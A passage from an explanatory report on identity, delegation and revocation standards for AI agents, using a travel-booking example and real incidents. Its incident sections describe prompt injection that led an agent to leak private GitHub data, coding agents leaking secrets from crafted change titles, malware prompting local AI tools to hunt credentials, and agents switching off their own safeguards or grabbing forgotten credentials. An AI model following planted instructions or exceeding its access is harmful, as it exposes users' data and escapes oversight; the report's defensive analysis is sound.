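The outer `act` names the agent now calling the hotel, and the inner one names the agent before it. Under the standard, earlier actors are for information only, so the hotel should base its decision on the employee and the hotel agent. The record also leaves out the earlier limits, so the hotel can see that the hotel agent may spend $200, but not that the travel agent had $600 to share. It has to trust that the authorization server applied the narrowing rule.

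*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for extending and checking such chains. Its six versions differ in how much of the chain a service can see and whether the service receives cryptographic evidence or only a declaration. The choice affects privacy, because the hotel could see from a full chain which other companies' agents worked on the trip.

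#### Transaction tokens and chaining between organisations

Transaction Tokens carry the details of a request from one internal service to the next. If the travel agent called the agency's booking system, and that system then called the agency's payment system, the payment system could still identify who made the original request and what they asked for. NIST expects these tokens to help ensure that authority narrows at each step.

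They are best suited to a group of services that one organisation controls. For calls that leave the organisation, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Campbell and Parecki, 2026) describes a two-stage exchange. The agency's authorization server issues a signed grant, and the hotel's authorization server exchanges it for a token of its own. The hotel's systems then need to process only the hotel's tokens, but the hotel has to trust the agency's server to describe the employee and the permission correctly.

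#### Capability tokens

A capability token lists what its holder may do, so a service doesn't need to keep its own list of who may do what. This suits agents that exist for a few minutes, because a service doesn't have to register each one first. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes tokens that an agent can narrow and pass on. Each token names its holder's identity, and a service can require the holder to prove control of that identity's key.

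In their example, a user gives a coordinating agent called Atlas $5,000 for a trip from Los Angeles to Paris. Atlas gives a flight agent up to $1,500, and other agents handle hotels, restaurants and local transport. At this stage the agents may only place holds. Once the user approves the whole plan, Atlas revokes these tokens and issues new ones that allow each agent to pay a more precise amount. Every service checks the chain back to the user and refuses a token if any step widened the limits.

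The services' check compares each grant with the one above it, so it wouldn't stop Atlas from giving all four agents $1,500 each, or $6,000 in total. The user's approval of the plan is a better safeguard against this, because the user can see the total before anyone pays. Subramanian and Sengupta also acknowledge that how to decide whether a grant is narrower depends on the field. Software can easily tell that $200 is less than $600, but it is harder to tell whether "a hotel near the meeting" is narrower than "a hotel in central Denver".

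#### Authenticated delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OpenID Connect, the login system built on OAuth. One token would identify the user, another would identify the agent, and a delegation token would link the two and set out what the agent may do. A service could then check the delegation from a person to an agent without relying on a shared login. For the hotel agent, the service would also need evidence of the further delegation and a rule for comparing that agent's limits with the employee's original limits.

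### Whether every service can check the whole chain

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues argued that no production-ready standard lets every service in a chain trace the authority back to the person who gave it. Their reasons were that no widely deployed token contains a chain that each service can verify cryptographically, and that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. For example, the hotel may call a permission `room.reserve` while the travel agent's grant contains `lodging.book`, and software can't tell from the names whether one includes the other.

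In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) found no consistent way to represent delegated actors across OAuth's token types. In June, Prasad and colleagues wrote that token exchange still had no interoperable rules for validating a delegation path. Both documents propose solutions, but they are drafts that anyone can submit to the IETF, and McGuinness's was due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless someone renewed it. Campbell and Parecki's cross-domain work was at draft 14 in June. AIMS, an agent identity draft, was less mature. Its security section read "TODO Security" when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it.

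The case is strongest for chains that cross several organisations. Inside one company, a single authorization server can check every step, and every service can rely on the result. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block already uses a combination of OAuth and workload identity standards in production. AP2 and Verifiable Intent let a merchant verify that a person delegated a purchase to an agent, though neither is a finished standard.

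For the employee's trip, avoiding a long chain is probably safest today. The hotel agent, which has no authority to pay, can search for rooms and send its choice to the travel agent, which makes both bookings with one card that has a $600 limit. The airline and the hotel then deal only with the travel agent, under one grant, and the card company tracks the spending.

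## What a valid credential does not show about the agent

When a booking arrives with a valid signature, the airline may be tempted to reason like this:

1. The credential is valid.
2. It belongs to the employee's travel agent.
3. The employee authorized that agent to book a flight.
4. So the employee wants this booking.

The table tests the argument on four cases in which the credential stays valid.

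| What happened | Does the credential belong to whoever used it? | Did the employee authorize them? | Does the employee want the booking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copied the agent's key | No | No | Almost certainly not |
| Someone started a second copy of the agent | The airline can't tell which copy signed | Only if the permission covers copies | Perhaps, but not twice |
| The model or the system prompt changed | Yes, though the software differs | The employee approved the earlier version | Unknown |
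| A web page misled the agent | Yes | Yes | No |

Secure hardware helps against the thief, and separate keys help the airline tell copies apart. The misled agent is the hardest case because the first three statements are all true and the conclusion is still false. A permission covers a range of actions, and the employee wants only a few of them. "One seat to Denver for up to $400" might authorize 40 flights, 37 of which are useless to the employee because they arrive too late for the meeting. Otsuka and colleagues call this kind of hijacking puppeteering, and point out that the identity system cannot detect that somebody else has taken control.

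Stealing a valid credential may not take much skill. Ganesan cites a survey of public GitHub pages that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid. Otsuka and colleagues warn that hundreds of copies of one agent could each cast a vote or leave a rating, which takes only computing power, whereas a human fraudster has to recruit accomplices. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that an agent can go beyond its old limits when it gets a new model, tool or credential, without anyone at the institution deciding that it should.

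### A misled agent on GitHub

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on an agent connected to a GitHub account through GitHub's MCP server. The researchers set up an account with a public repository and several private ones. They posted instructions for the agent in an issue, a report that anyone can write, in the public repository.

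The account's owner then asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent followed the instructions in the planted issue, read the private repositories, and published what it found in a proposed change to the Pacman game. The published information included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Ganesan lists this among documented incidents, but it was a demonstration on test repositories. It shows that the attack was possible but not how often it succeeds, and newer models may resist it better. By default, the agent's software asked for approval before each tool call, though Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

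None of the four standards would have stopped the leak. The credential was genuine, so a DSS signature on every request would have verified. A passkey prevents sign-in at the wrong site, but the agent was signed in to the correct site when it read and leaked the data. A PIV card would have confirmed that the account belonged to a vetted person, which was not in question. An issuer could write "this repository only" into a Verified ID credential, but GitHub would have to enforce the limit, and it could do that equally well with an ordinary token.

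Invariant Labs found no flaw in the MCP server's code and recommends restricting the agent to the repositories it needs. Its sample policy allows one repository per session, which would have blocked this leak. The company sells software that enforces such policies, but the advice doesn't depend on the product. GitHub (2025) later added a scan for secrets in tool calls involving public repositories. The scan should stop an agent from publishing an API key but would presumably miss a salary, which doesn't look like a credential.

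### Stolen tokens in the Nx attack

JavaScript developers download shared code packages from a registry called npm. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with about six million installs a week. *S1ngularity*, the project's own account by Strumpflohner, reports that an attacker proposed a change to Nx with commands in its title. An automated check printed the title without making it safe, and so ran the commands with the project's permissions. The attacker used that access to start the publishing process with a substitute script, which sent out the project's npm token.

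This was an injection attack on ordinary software. Ganesan reports a similar attack on AI agents in 2026. Several coding agents running in automated build systems followed instructions in the crafted title of a proposed change and leaked secrets from their environment.

The malicious Nx packages stayed online for about four hours. They searched each computer for credentials and uploaded what they found to public GitHub repositories. Accounts of the attack, including Ganesan's, usually give the scale as 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines. In the original analysis, GitGuardian (2025), a company that detects leaked secrets, found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories, and its summary counts each repository as one machine. A machine that installed the package twice might have produced two repositories. About half the secrets still worked when GitGuardian checked.

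Two days later, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets. The malware had also tried to get AI tools on the victims' computers to search for credentials. It targeted these tools on 366 machines, but only 95 produced the file it requested. GitGuardian thinks many of the tools refused. Some did so explicitly, but others may have failed to run.

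Digital signatures could have limited the damage, but only if the keys were well protected. A service that requires a fresh signature doesn't accept a copied token. However, the malware also collected SSH keys, which are signing keys that developers often keep in ordinary files. PIV addresses this weakness by requiring that an authentication key never leave the card. A build server can keep its key in similar hardware instead of on a card.

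A passkey protects the login to GitHub, but not the tokens that GitHub issues afterwards. A passkey would have been more useful at npm if a person had to approve every release. Nx has since replaced its long-lived npm token with short-lived ones and requires manual two-factor approval for releases. Verified ID would have made little difference, because the thieves never had to prove anything about themselves.

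### The Shai-Hulud worm

The Shai-Hulud worm steals developers' credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of the packages they maintain. When other developers install those packages, the worm steals their credentials too. It has returned in several waves since 2025, and the two in 2026 worked in different ways.

#### May 2026: genuine records for malicious packages

SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for software builds, analysed the wave that began on 11 May. Attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a maker of web development tools, and the worm spread to more than 170 packages.

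The attackers first submitted a proposed change that ran their code in TanStack's build system and planted malicious files in a shared store. The project's normal release process later loaded those files. The attackers' code then read a short-lived token from the build process's memory and used it to publish. Akamai points out that every earlier wave had begun with a stolen credential, but this one did not. Nx had adopted this kind of short-lived token after its own attack.

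Each malicious package came with a signed attestation that named the correct repository and release process. The attestations were accurate because that process had run, but it had also run the attackers' code.

SLSA argues that stronger isolation would have prevented the attack. At its Build Level 3, one build can't tamper with files that another will use, and no build can reach the signing credentials. npm's records meet only Level 2, which doesn't require isolation, although some reports credited the packages with Level 3. Packages also appeared during both release runs, even though both runs failed. A simple alert for that combination could have exposed the attack within minutes.

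None of the four standards would have prevented this wave. The signatures were valid, and the claim about where the packages came from was true. A passkey approval at the start of the release might not have helped either, because a maintainer's legitimate change had triggered the release.

#### August 2026: tokens that skip two-factor approval

The August wave started with keyv, a storage library with over 600 million downloads in the previous month. Zscaler reports that the attackers took over the maintainer's GitHub account and added malicious code to the source, so the project's own release process built the infected packages and at least some carried authentic attestations. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports over 400 infected packages. The security company Aikido later found at least 868, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm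 packages*.

This time the worm could republish a victim's packages only if it found an npm token allowed to publish without two-factor authentication. Requiring a passkey for every release would have blocked this route, but not the one through keyv's own release process. A passkey on the maintainer's GitHub account might also have helped, depending on how the attackers got in.

The worm recorded its changes to repositories under the author name "claude", the name of the AI model. Anyone can type any name in that field. If Claude's real changes always carried a DSS signature from a known key, a project could have rejected the imitations. Verified ID and PIV could prove a maintainer's identity, but the worm acts with the maintainer's own access, so the package would still be infected even though the identity was correct.

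Elastic Security Labs also found that the worm adds a startup command to the settings of Claude Code, a coding agent. A developer who starts a session in an infected repository runs the malware before giving the agent any task.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, attackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. US agencies blame North Korea, which denies it. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises the company's investigation. In September, a Binance engineer interviewed for a fake job and downloaded a test assignment that contained malware. The attackers spread from that device to two others and reached the wallet tools by 29 October. They then used employees' stolen credentials to start the first transfers, worth almost $400 million, through Binance's internal signing service.

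Binance includes "compromised internal AI tooling" in its list of the attackers' methods. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the wallet engineers' devices. Greig doesn't explain how. The attackers may have misled a model, or simply replaced a program, since they could swap legitimate tools for malicious ones. The case is therefore weak evidence about AI agents but much better evidence about signing services, because anyone who can send instructions to such a service gets valid signatures without stealing the key.

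For that reason, DSS would not have helped. PIV vetting wouldn't have either, because the engineers were real employees. Requiring a passkey approval on a separate device for each large transfer might have slowed the attackers, but Binance says they also used an "advanced transaction-authorisation method", so they may have bypassed it.

Verified ID could have helped at the beginning if the engineer had asked the recruiter for a credential from the supposed employer. An impostor posing as staff of a real company would not have had one. But a recruiter for an invented company could have issued one, so the engineer would still have had to check the issuer.

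### Checking the process with SPIFFE and WIMSE

These attacks are a reason to check the software behind a credential as well as the key. SPIFFE, the open standard that NIST recommends for identifying running software, does this before it issues the credential. Its main implementation, SPIRE, runs a background program on each server. According to Otsuka and colleagues, an administrator registers the properties that a process must have. For the travel agent, the entry might contain:

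```
Identity:            spiffe://agency.example/travel-agent
Operating-system user:   1204
Service account:         travel
Software image:          [hash of the approved image]
```

The travel agent's process requests its identity from SPIRE without presenting a password or key. SPIRE looks up the process's properties and compares them with the entry. If they match, it issues a short-lived certificate or token. The agent and the booking system can then use their certificates to authenticate each other over an encrypted connection.

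With this arrangement, there is no long-lived secret in a file for malware like that in the Nx packages to steal, and another program on the server can't get the travel agent's identity just by requesting it. But malicious code inside the agent's own process has all the properties SPIRE checks. If the agency approves a software image that contains an infected package, SPIRE will issue the certificate as usual. Short-lived credentials also pass through memory, which is where the attackers found TanStack's token.

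An encrypted connection identifies only the two parties at its ends. If the travel agent's request passes through a gateway on its way to the payment system, the payment system's connection identifies the gateway, not the agent. An IETF working group, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), is developing ways to carry the agent's identity past the gateway. In one of them, the agent creates a proof token for each request by signing its method, address and time, along with a random value. The payment system can check this signature even though the request came through the gateway.

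AIMS, the agent identity draft, combines these tools with OAuth and adds credentials that bind an agent to its human or organisational owner. It was an individual proposal when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026. By November, Ganesan was citing it as a WIMSE working group document, so it has gained some support.

### What hardware can measure

Hardware can provide stronger evidence about a key or about the software that uses it.

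| Evidence | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Key attestation | The private key is in secure hardware that won't export it | Which program asks for signatures, on most desktop computers |
| Boot measurement | The software that a machine loaded as it started | What happens in memory later |
| Confidential computing | The code and data loaded into a protected environment | What the software reads afterwards |

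A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) records the boot sequence as a chain of hashes. Before each component runs, the machine updates a stored value:

new value = SHA-256(old value + hash of the component)

Changing any component or the load order changes the final value. Software can add to the chain but can't reset the value without restarting the machine.

Confidential computing shields a program even from the machine's operating system. It also lets a distant party check the program, which for the travel agent could work like this:

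1. The processor hashes the agent's code and data as it loads them into the protected environment. The result is the measurement.
2. The travel system sends a random challenge.
3. The processor signs the challenge, the measurement and a hash of the agent's public key, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
4. The travel system checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one the agency approved. If they match, it accepts the agent's key.

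This would detect an edited system prompt if the processor measured the prompt. It would also detect a replaced model if the model runs inside the environment. If the model runs on another company's servers, neither the measurement nor Binding Agent ID's fingerprint detects the replacement. Otsuka and colleagues describe a technique called SVIP that could help. It uses a model's internal states as evidence that this particular model produced an answer, so a model company couldn't quietly substitute another.

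The measurement doesn't distinguish copies either. A thousand machines loaded with the same software all produce the same measurement, so each machine still needs its own key.

#### Why a measurement doesn't predict behaviour

An agent's next action depends on more than its software:

action = f(program, model, instructions, material read, random choices)

A measurement covers at most the first three. If a planted instruction on a hotel's website leads the agent to book a suite, no measured file changes, so an attestation made after the bad booking would be identical to the one made before it.

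Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same agent can act differently on the same material. Even without randomness, a hash only identifies the model. Someone has to run the model on a particular web page to find out what it does with that page.

Evidence about behaviour therefore has to come from tests and monitoring. Hsu and colleagues propose a signed profile for each agent a financial institution deploys. The profile states how independently the agent acts, where it operates, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. The travel agent's profile might state that it books domestic trips, never changes existing bookings, and waits for approval before each purchase. Testers could refute this by finding one purchase made without approval, or by showing from the logs that employees approve every request without reading it.

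The institution can assert the profile, test it, or have an independent assessor repeat the tests. The profile expires after a set time, and a new model, extra tools or wider credentials can void it sooner. The airline would learn more about the agent's conduct from this profile than from a certificate. But attackers will look for pages that the testers didn't think of, and the proposal is still a working draft.

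### Extend the existing standards or start again?

Otsuka and colleagues argue that certificates, like every other current mechanism, authenticate the container and not the content. By content they mean the model, its instructions and the intent behind its next action. They want agent identity designed from first principles, partly because an agent's context resets often and it has no stable trait to base an identity on.

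They sketch an alternative in which identity is a running estimate instead of a credential that is either valid or not. One layer would record what the agent and its principal declare, and a second would record what outside systems observe the agent doing. A third would combine them into a confidence score, which would fall as the two diverged. They give no formula for the score and report no test of it. An airline would still have to turn the score into a yes or no for each ticket, and an agent with a perfect record would keep its high score until its first bad booking.

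NIST treats existing standards as the foundation for agents, though it expects them to evolve, and it doesn't rely on credentials alone. It warns that agents given broad access may use unexpected tools, delete whole datasets, or find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. It therefore recommends tightly limited permissions and, for agents on a user's own computer, a sandbox where the agent can run code without reaching the rest of the machine. Ganesan's review of other attacks on coding agents supports putting such limits outside the agent, because some safeguards ran inside the agents they were meant to restrain and text in a repository could switch them off.

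Neither side tested its position. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources, and NIST's post draws on public comments and conversations with industry. The incidents provide some independent evidence, but they are a few well-publicised cases rather than a representative sample.

The Nx theft and the worm's spread in August support NIST's position. The attackers used long-lived tokens that worked from any computer, and the standards NIST recommends already offer replacements. The GitHub demonstration and the May wave support the diagnosis by Otsuka and colleagues, since every credential was valid. But those two cases also had conventional remedies that didn't require a new kind of agent identity: limiting access to one repository at a time, isolating builds, and sending an alert when a failed build publishes a package.

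Otsuka and colleagues ask whether cryptography can ever prove intent, or whether human oversight has to take over. If cryptography can't, a redesigned credential would fail to prove intent just as current ones do. Their case for new standards is stronger for long chains of delegation, where existing tokens leave out information that a service needs.

In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response to NIST's agent identity project, the identity company SpruceID considers existing standards foundational but incomplete, particularly for delegation chains. It proposes adding verifiable credentials, which it sells. It compares prompt injection to holding a photograph up to a face scanner. Designers of face scanners expect such attempts and combine detection with other controls that limit the harm when detection fails. SpruceID argues that limits on an agent's permissions should similarly contain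 the damage when an injection succeeds.

How well a permission limits the agent depends on how well the employee can describe the trip in advance. Adding "arrives before 10:00" would rule out the 37 useless flights, but the employee has to think of it first.

SpruceID suggests that NIST build a demonstration in which an agent works across several organisations, and use it to compare the security, scale and running costs of OAuth delegation with those of credentials that carry permissions. The comparison would be more useful if the testers also planted malicious instructions in the material the agent reads and measured how much damage the agent could do under each system.

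## Recognition and revocation between organisations

An administrator at the travel agency decides which AI agents exist and what they may do, and can switch them off. The airline has no such control over the agency's agents. Before it recognises an agent's credential, it needs a reason to trust the issuer, an agreed meaning for the credential's claims, and someone who will answer for a bad booking.

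Suppose the agent presents a credential issued by the agency, containing the claim "may request government fares for this employee". The airline can check the signature in milliseconds, but it still has to find out whether agency.example belongs to a real federal agency, whether the claim covers a holiday added to the end of a work trip, and who pays if the employee never asked for the ticket.

### Whom the airline has to trust

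| | FIDO | PIV | Verified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the key | The airline, which registered it | Certification authorities under the federal root | Any issuer the airline chooses to accept |
| Who defines the claims | The airline | Federal policy | Each issuer |
| Who answers for mistakes | The airline or its customer, under their own terms | The issuing agency, under federal rules | Depends on what the airline and issuer have agreed |
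| How to add an organisation | Each user registers again | The organisation goes through federal approval | The airline adds an issuer to its list |

FIDO needs the least trust in outsiders, but the airline learns nothing about the customer that it didn't establish itself. With Verified ID, the airline also gets information from other organisations, but has to judge the source. If 40 airlines each needed an agreement with each of 50 agencies, that would take 2,000 agreements. With a common authority, as in PIV, each of the 90 organisations joins once, but a bad decision by the authority affects all of them.

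### NIST's agent identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products, is planning a project on agent identity. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from February, list six standards it might use:

| Standard | Possible use |
|---|---|
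| Model Context Protocol | Connecting agents to tools and data |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1, with extensions | Granting access |
| OpenID Connect | Passing on information about a user's login and consent |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Identifying running agent software |
| System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) | Creating, updating and removing agent identities across systems |
| Next Generation Access Control | Enforcing detailed access policies |

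FIDO, PIV and verifiable credentials are not on the list. Booth and colleagues invite suggestions for other standards.

They propose to start with agents inside enterprises, for uses such as office work, security analysis and software development. The first phase would exclude external agents from untrusted sources, though later phases could cover public-facing agents and those of individuals. The travel agent is one of these external agents to an airline that has no arrangement with the agency. The first phase could therefore help the agent log in to the agency's travel system but probably not buy the ticket.

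The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, reports over 600 formal responses and describes the demonstration project as planned. NIST has published a summary of the comments on an online resource hub. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the current stage as "Soliciting Comments". The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper has "AI". NIST now reviews feedback on a rolling basis and has yet to draft a project description, so a working example is probably some way off.

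### Agent cards, company credentials and European wallets

A2A, the protocol for messages between agents, is one of several other efforts that address parts of the problem on the open web. It uses agent cards, which are files that describe an agent's skills and the login methods it accepts, usually kept at a fixed address on the provider's website. The travel agent could read a hotel agent's card to learn how to send it a search. Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2025, and the protocol now supports signed cards. However, signing is optional, and a signature shows only who wrote the card, so a fraudulent hotel agent can have a correctly signed one.

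The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system that can identify the organisation behind an agent. Companies and other legal entities have 20-character codes, called LEIs, which banks already use to identify parties to financial trades. The newer verifiable LEI turns the code into a signed credential. GLEIF approves the issuers, an issuer checks the company and its representatives, and the company can then obtain credentials for people in particular roles. An airline that trusts GLEIF could use this chain to identify a travel company it has never dealt with.

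GLEIF designed the role credentials for people, so the travel company would need another credential that links the agent to the company and sets out the agent's authority. The code shows only that the company exists and who it is, so a dishonest company can have one too.

In the European Union, much of the trust comes from law. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer its citizens and residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Governments publish lists of approved providers, services must register before they request data from a wallet, and users can choose which details to share. Many private services that must use strong authentication, such as banks, will have to accept the wallets from around the end of 2027.

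The regulation requires the wallet to be under its user's sole control, so it is poorly suited to an agent that signs in overnight. A person could instead use the wallet to approve the agent's permission. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a business wallet, which would let companies prove their identity and authorize representatives. The business wallet could eventually help services identify the company behind an agent, but they would still need common terms for what the agent may do.

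### The Personal Agent Protocol

On 20 September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, from shopping in its store. According to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the site from Muse entirely. Amazon cited concerns about security, privacy and transparency.

Sixteen days later, Meta and Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. Its early partners included Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, notes that Stripe and Shopify were already on a rival protocol run by Visa.

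The Personal Agent Protocol is meant to replace a company's choice between blocking an agent and letting it do everything the user can. According to its website, a company publishes a file called `poppy.json` at a fixed address. The file tells agents how to sign in and what they can use. The user normally signs in on the company's own page, through OAuth, and chooses what access to grant. That access lasts until the user or the company revokes it.

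An airline's file might include the following lines, adapted from an example in the specification:

```
"scopes": {
  "trips:read":  "See your bookings",
  "trips:write": "Book, change and cancel flights"
},
"scope_hints": {
  "trips:read":  { "changes": "none", "personal_data": true },
  "trips:write": { "changes": "irreversible", "personal_data": true }
}
```

Each company names its own permissions, but the hints use common terms, so the travel agent can tell that `trips:write` allows irreversible changes even if it has never used this airline. The hints don't show whether the permission has a price limit.

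The company also decides which personal agents to allow. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes Datalayer software that implements the October draft. The agent has its own keys and signs statements about itself and its session, and DPoP ties its tokens to a key. The airline can therefore recognise the agent, but it still has to decide whether to trust the agent's provider.

The agent can also sign in with the user's email and password if the company allows it, which could bring back the password sharing NIST objects to. Charles's software keeps such credentials away from the model, but other developers may be less careful.

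Version 1.0 of the Personal Agent Protocol came out on 13 November. Sierra's *Bret Taylor*, a page that lists the co-founder's announcements, describes it as enabled for every Muse user and every Shopify merchant. Four days after the release, Park (2026), in *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개*, a post on a Korean developers' forum, checked the files of three Shopify shops and the banking service Mercury. All four still used version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent that supported only the new version couldn't use them. Four files are a small sample, and the shops may have updated since.

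The protocol has more than 100 design partners, but Park shows that even the three partners Sierra presented as live differed widely. Mercury accepts transfer requests, subject to the account's approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and retrieve a booking with its reference number and a surname, both of which anyone who has seen the boarding pass may know. It is still developing purchases within the conversation. The lender Synchrony was only exploring what it might offer. Signed approvals, and payments tied to them, are still on the protocol's roadmap, so resolving a disputed purchase would depend largely on the company's own records.

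### Must a service admit its customer's agent?

A company that adopts Poppy can still block any agent, so the protocol doesn't settle whether Amazon should have to admit an agent that its customer has authorised. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, has come closest to testing this in court.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label in its web traffic that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

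In March 2026 a district court issued an injunction against Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court found Amazon would probably win because Amazon itself had not authorised access by Perplexity's AI assistant, whether or not its customers had. An appeals court vacated the injunction on 4 August, reasoning that the assistant is a tool, so the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had argued for this result in a brief with the ACLU, welcomes it in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

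The decision does not give agents a right of access. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, emphasises how narrow it is. The judges limited it to the meaning of "access" in this law and on these facts, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in comments on McCarthy's post that Amazon might therefore have a claim against its own customers.

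The ruling may also not apply to the travel agent. Comet's users reached Amazon through their own computers, but the travel agent might run on its provider's servers. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what providers do to help their users, and Amazon is already raising the issue. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint in September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

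Customers have a good argument that shops should admit their agents. If a person may buy a kettle on a website, it is hard to see why they shouldn't be able to have software buy it for them. A shop with an unlimited right to refuse could also exclude agents for commercial reasons. Amazon and Meta were negotiating an end to the block in late November, and Radar Digital's *Amazon and Meta negotiate unblocking of the Muse AI agent* (2026) identifies advertising and search results as sticking points. Amazon earned $78 billion from advertising in its latest reported twelve months, and an agent that goes straight to a product may never show its user an ad.

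Even when a customer has authorised an agent, the shop may have to refund purchases the agent was misled into making, and it can't easily check how the agent's provider handles account data. Amazon's security concerns could be genuine even if it also wants to protect its advertising.

The dispute gives providers a reason to avoid any scheme that identifies agents, including Web Bot Auth, because a service can easily block an agent that identifies itself but may admit one that impersonates its user. Providers have more reason to adopt agent credentials if services promise to admit agents that meet published conditions.

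European payments law already works roughly this way for bank accounts. If a customer consents, a bank must give a licensed payment or account-information provider access to the account. The provider identifies itself to the bank with a certificate, and the law sets out who bears the loss from an unauthorised payment. A similar rule for shopping agents would require somebody to license or accredit them, which may be excessive for small purchases such as a kettle. Such a rule seems more reasonable for services that people can't easily replace, such as their bank.

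### How long a withdrawn permission keeps working

Suppose the airline does admit the travel agent. At 14:00 the meeting is cancelled, and the employee withdraws the agent's permission. The agent makes 10 calls a second, and its token is valid until 15:00. If the airline checks only the signature and the expiry time, the agent can still make

10 calls × 3,600 seconds = 36,000 calls

The token doesn't change when the grant is withdrawn. To stop the agent sooner, the airline needs shorter-lived tokens or notice of the withdrawal from the server that issued the grant.

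| How the airline finds out | Assumed delay | Calls after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| It waits for a one-hour token to expire | 60 minutes | 36,000 |
| It waits for a 15-minute token to expire | 15 minutes | 9,000 |
| It downloads a status list every 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 3,000 |
| It receives a security signal | 2 seconds | 20 |
| It asks the issuer at every call | Almost none | Almost none |

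**Expiry** needs no revocation notice. The agent has to fetch a new token regularly, and the issuer refuses to provide one once the employee has withdrawn the grant. If tokens are very short-lived, though, an outage at the issuer soon stops every agent that relies on it.

A **status list** is a signed file with at least one bit for each credential. Each credential contains its position in the list, and the issuer revokes the credential by changing the bit at that position from 0 to 1. W3C's version has at least 131,072 positions, which take up 16 kilobytes before compression. Because the airline downloads the whole list, the issuer can't tell which credential the airline is checking. The delay depends on how often the issuer publishes the list and how often the airline downloads it. If the issuer publishes a new list every 10 minutes and the airline downloads it every 5, the airline could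 keep accepting the agent's revoked credential for up to 15 minutes, or 9,000 calls.

**Shared security signals** reverse the direction by having the agency's server notify each subscribed service. Under the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, the server can send a signed message that a session has ended or a credential has changed. This is fast, but the agency and the airline must set up the connection in advance, and an airline that first dealt with the agent that morning probably hasn't done so. Messages can also get lost, so short expiry times remain useful.

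Checking a credential with the issuer at every call gives its most current status, but at 10 calls a second, one agent generates 36,000 queries an hour. The checks also give the issuer a detailed record of the services the agent uses. The airline could instead check before each purchase and accept a slightly old status for searches, since most calls would probably be harmless but a single one could buy a ticket. If the airline can't reach the issuer, it could still let the agent search but refuse to sell it tickets.

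Chains of agents are harder to stop. The rule for narrowing authority limits how long the hotel agent's grant can last, but it doesn't end that grant when the employee withdraws the travel agent's grant early. The hotel's authorization server may also have exchanged the agency's grant for its own token, which the agency can't cancel directly. Somebody has to record every onward grant and notify each service that accepted one. If notice of the withdrawal passes through two organisations that each check every 5 minutes, the delay can reach 10 minutes, long enough for 6,000 calls.

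Booth and colleagues suggest SCIM as a way to revoke agent identities across systems. Removing an agent's account should prevent new logins, but a service that doesn't check the account on each call may keep accepting tokens it has already issued. Revocation also doesn't undo what the agent has done, so if the agent bought a ticket before its account was removed, someone still has to cancel the booking.

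### Accountability without tracking everyone

If the agent books a ticket during the delay, the airline needs somebody to hold responsible. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding for this purpose. A simple way to bind agents to people would be to give each person one permanent identifier that all their agents use.

If an employee's agents used the same identifier at an airline, a pharmacy and a bookshop, the three companies could combine their records to track the employee's travel, health and reading. An agent may visit far more services than its user would have the patience to, so the combined record could be unusually complete.

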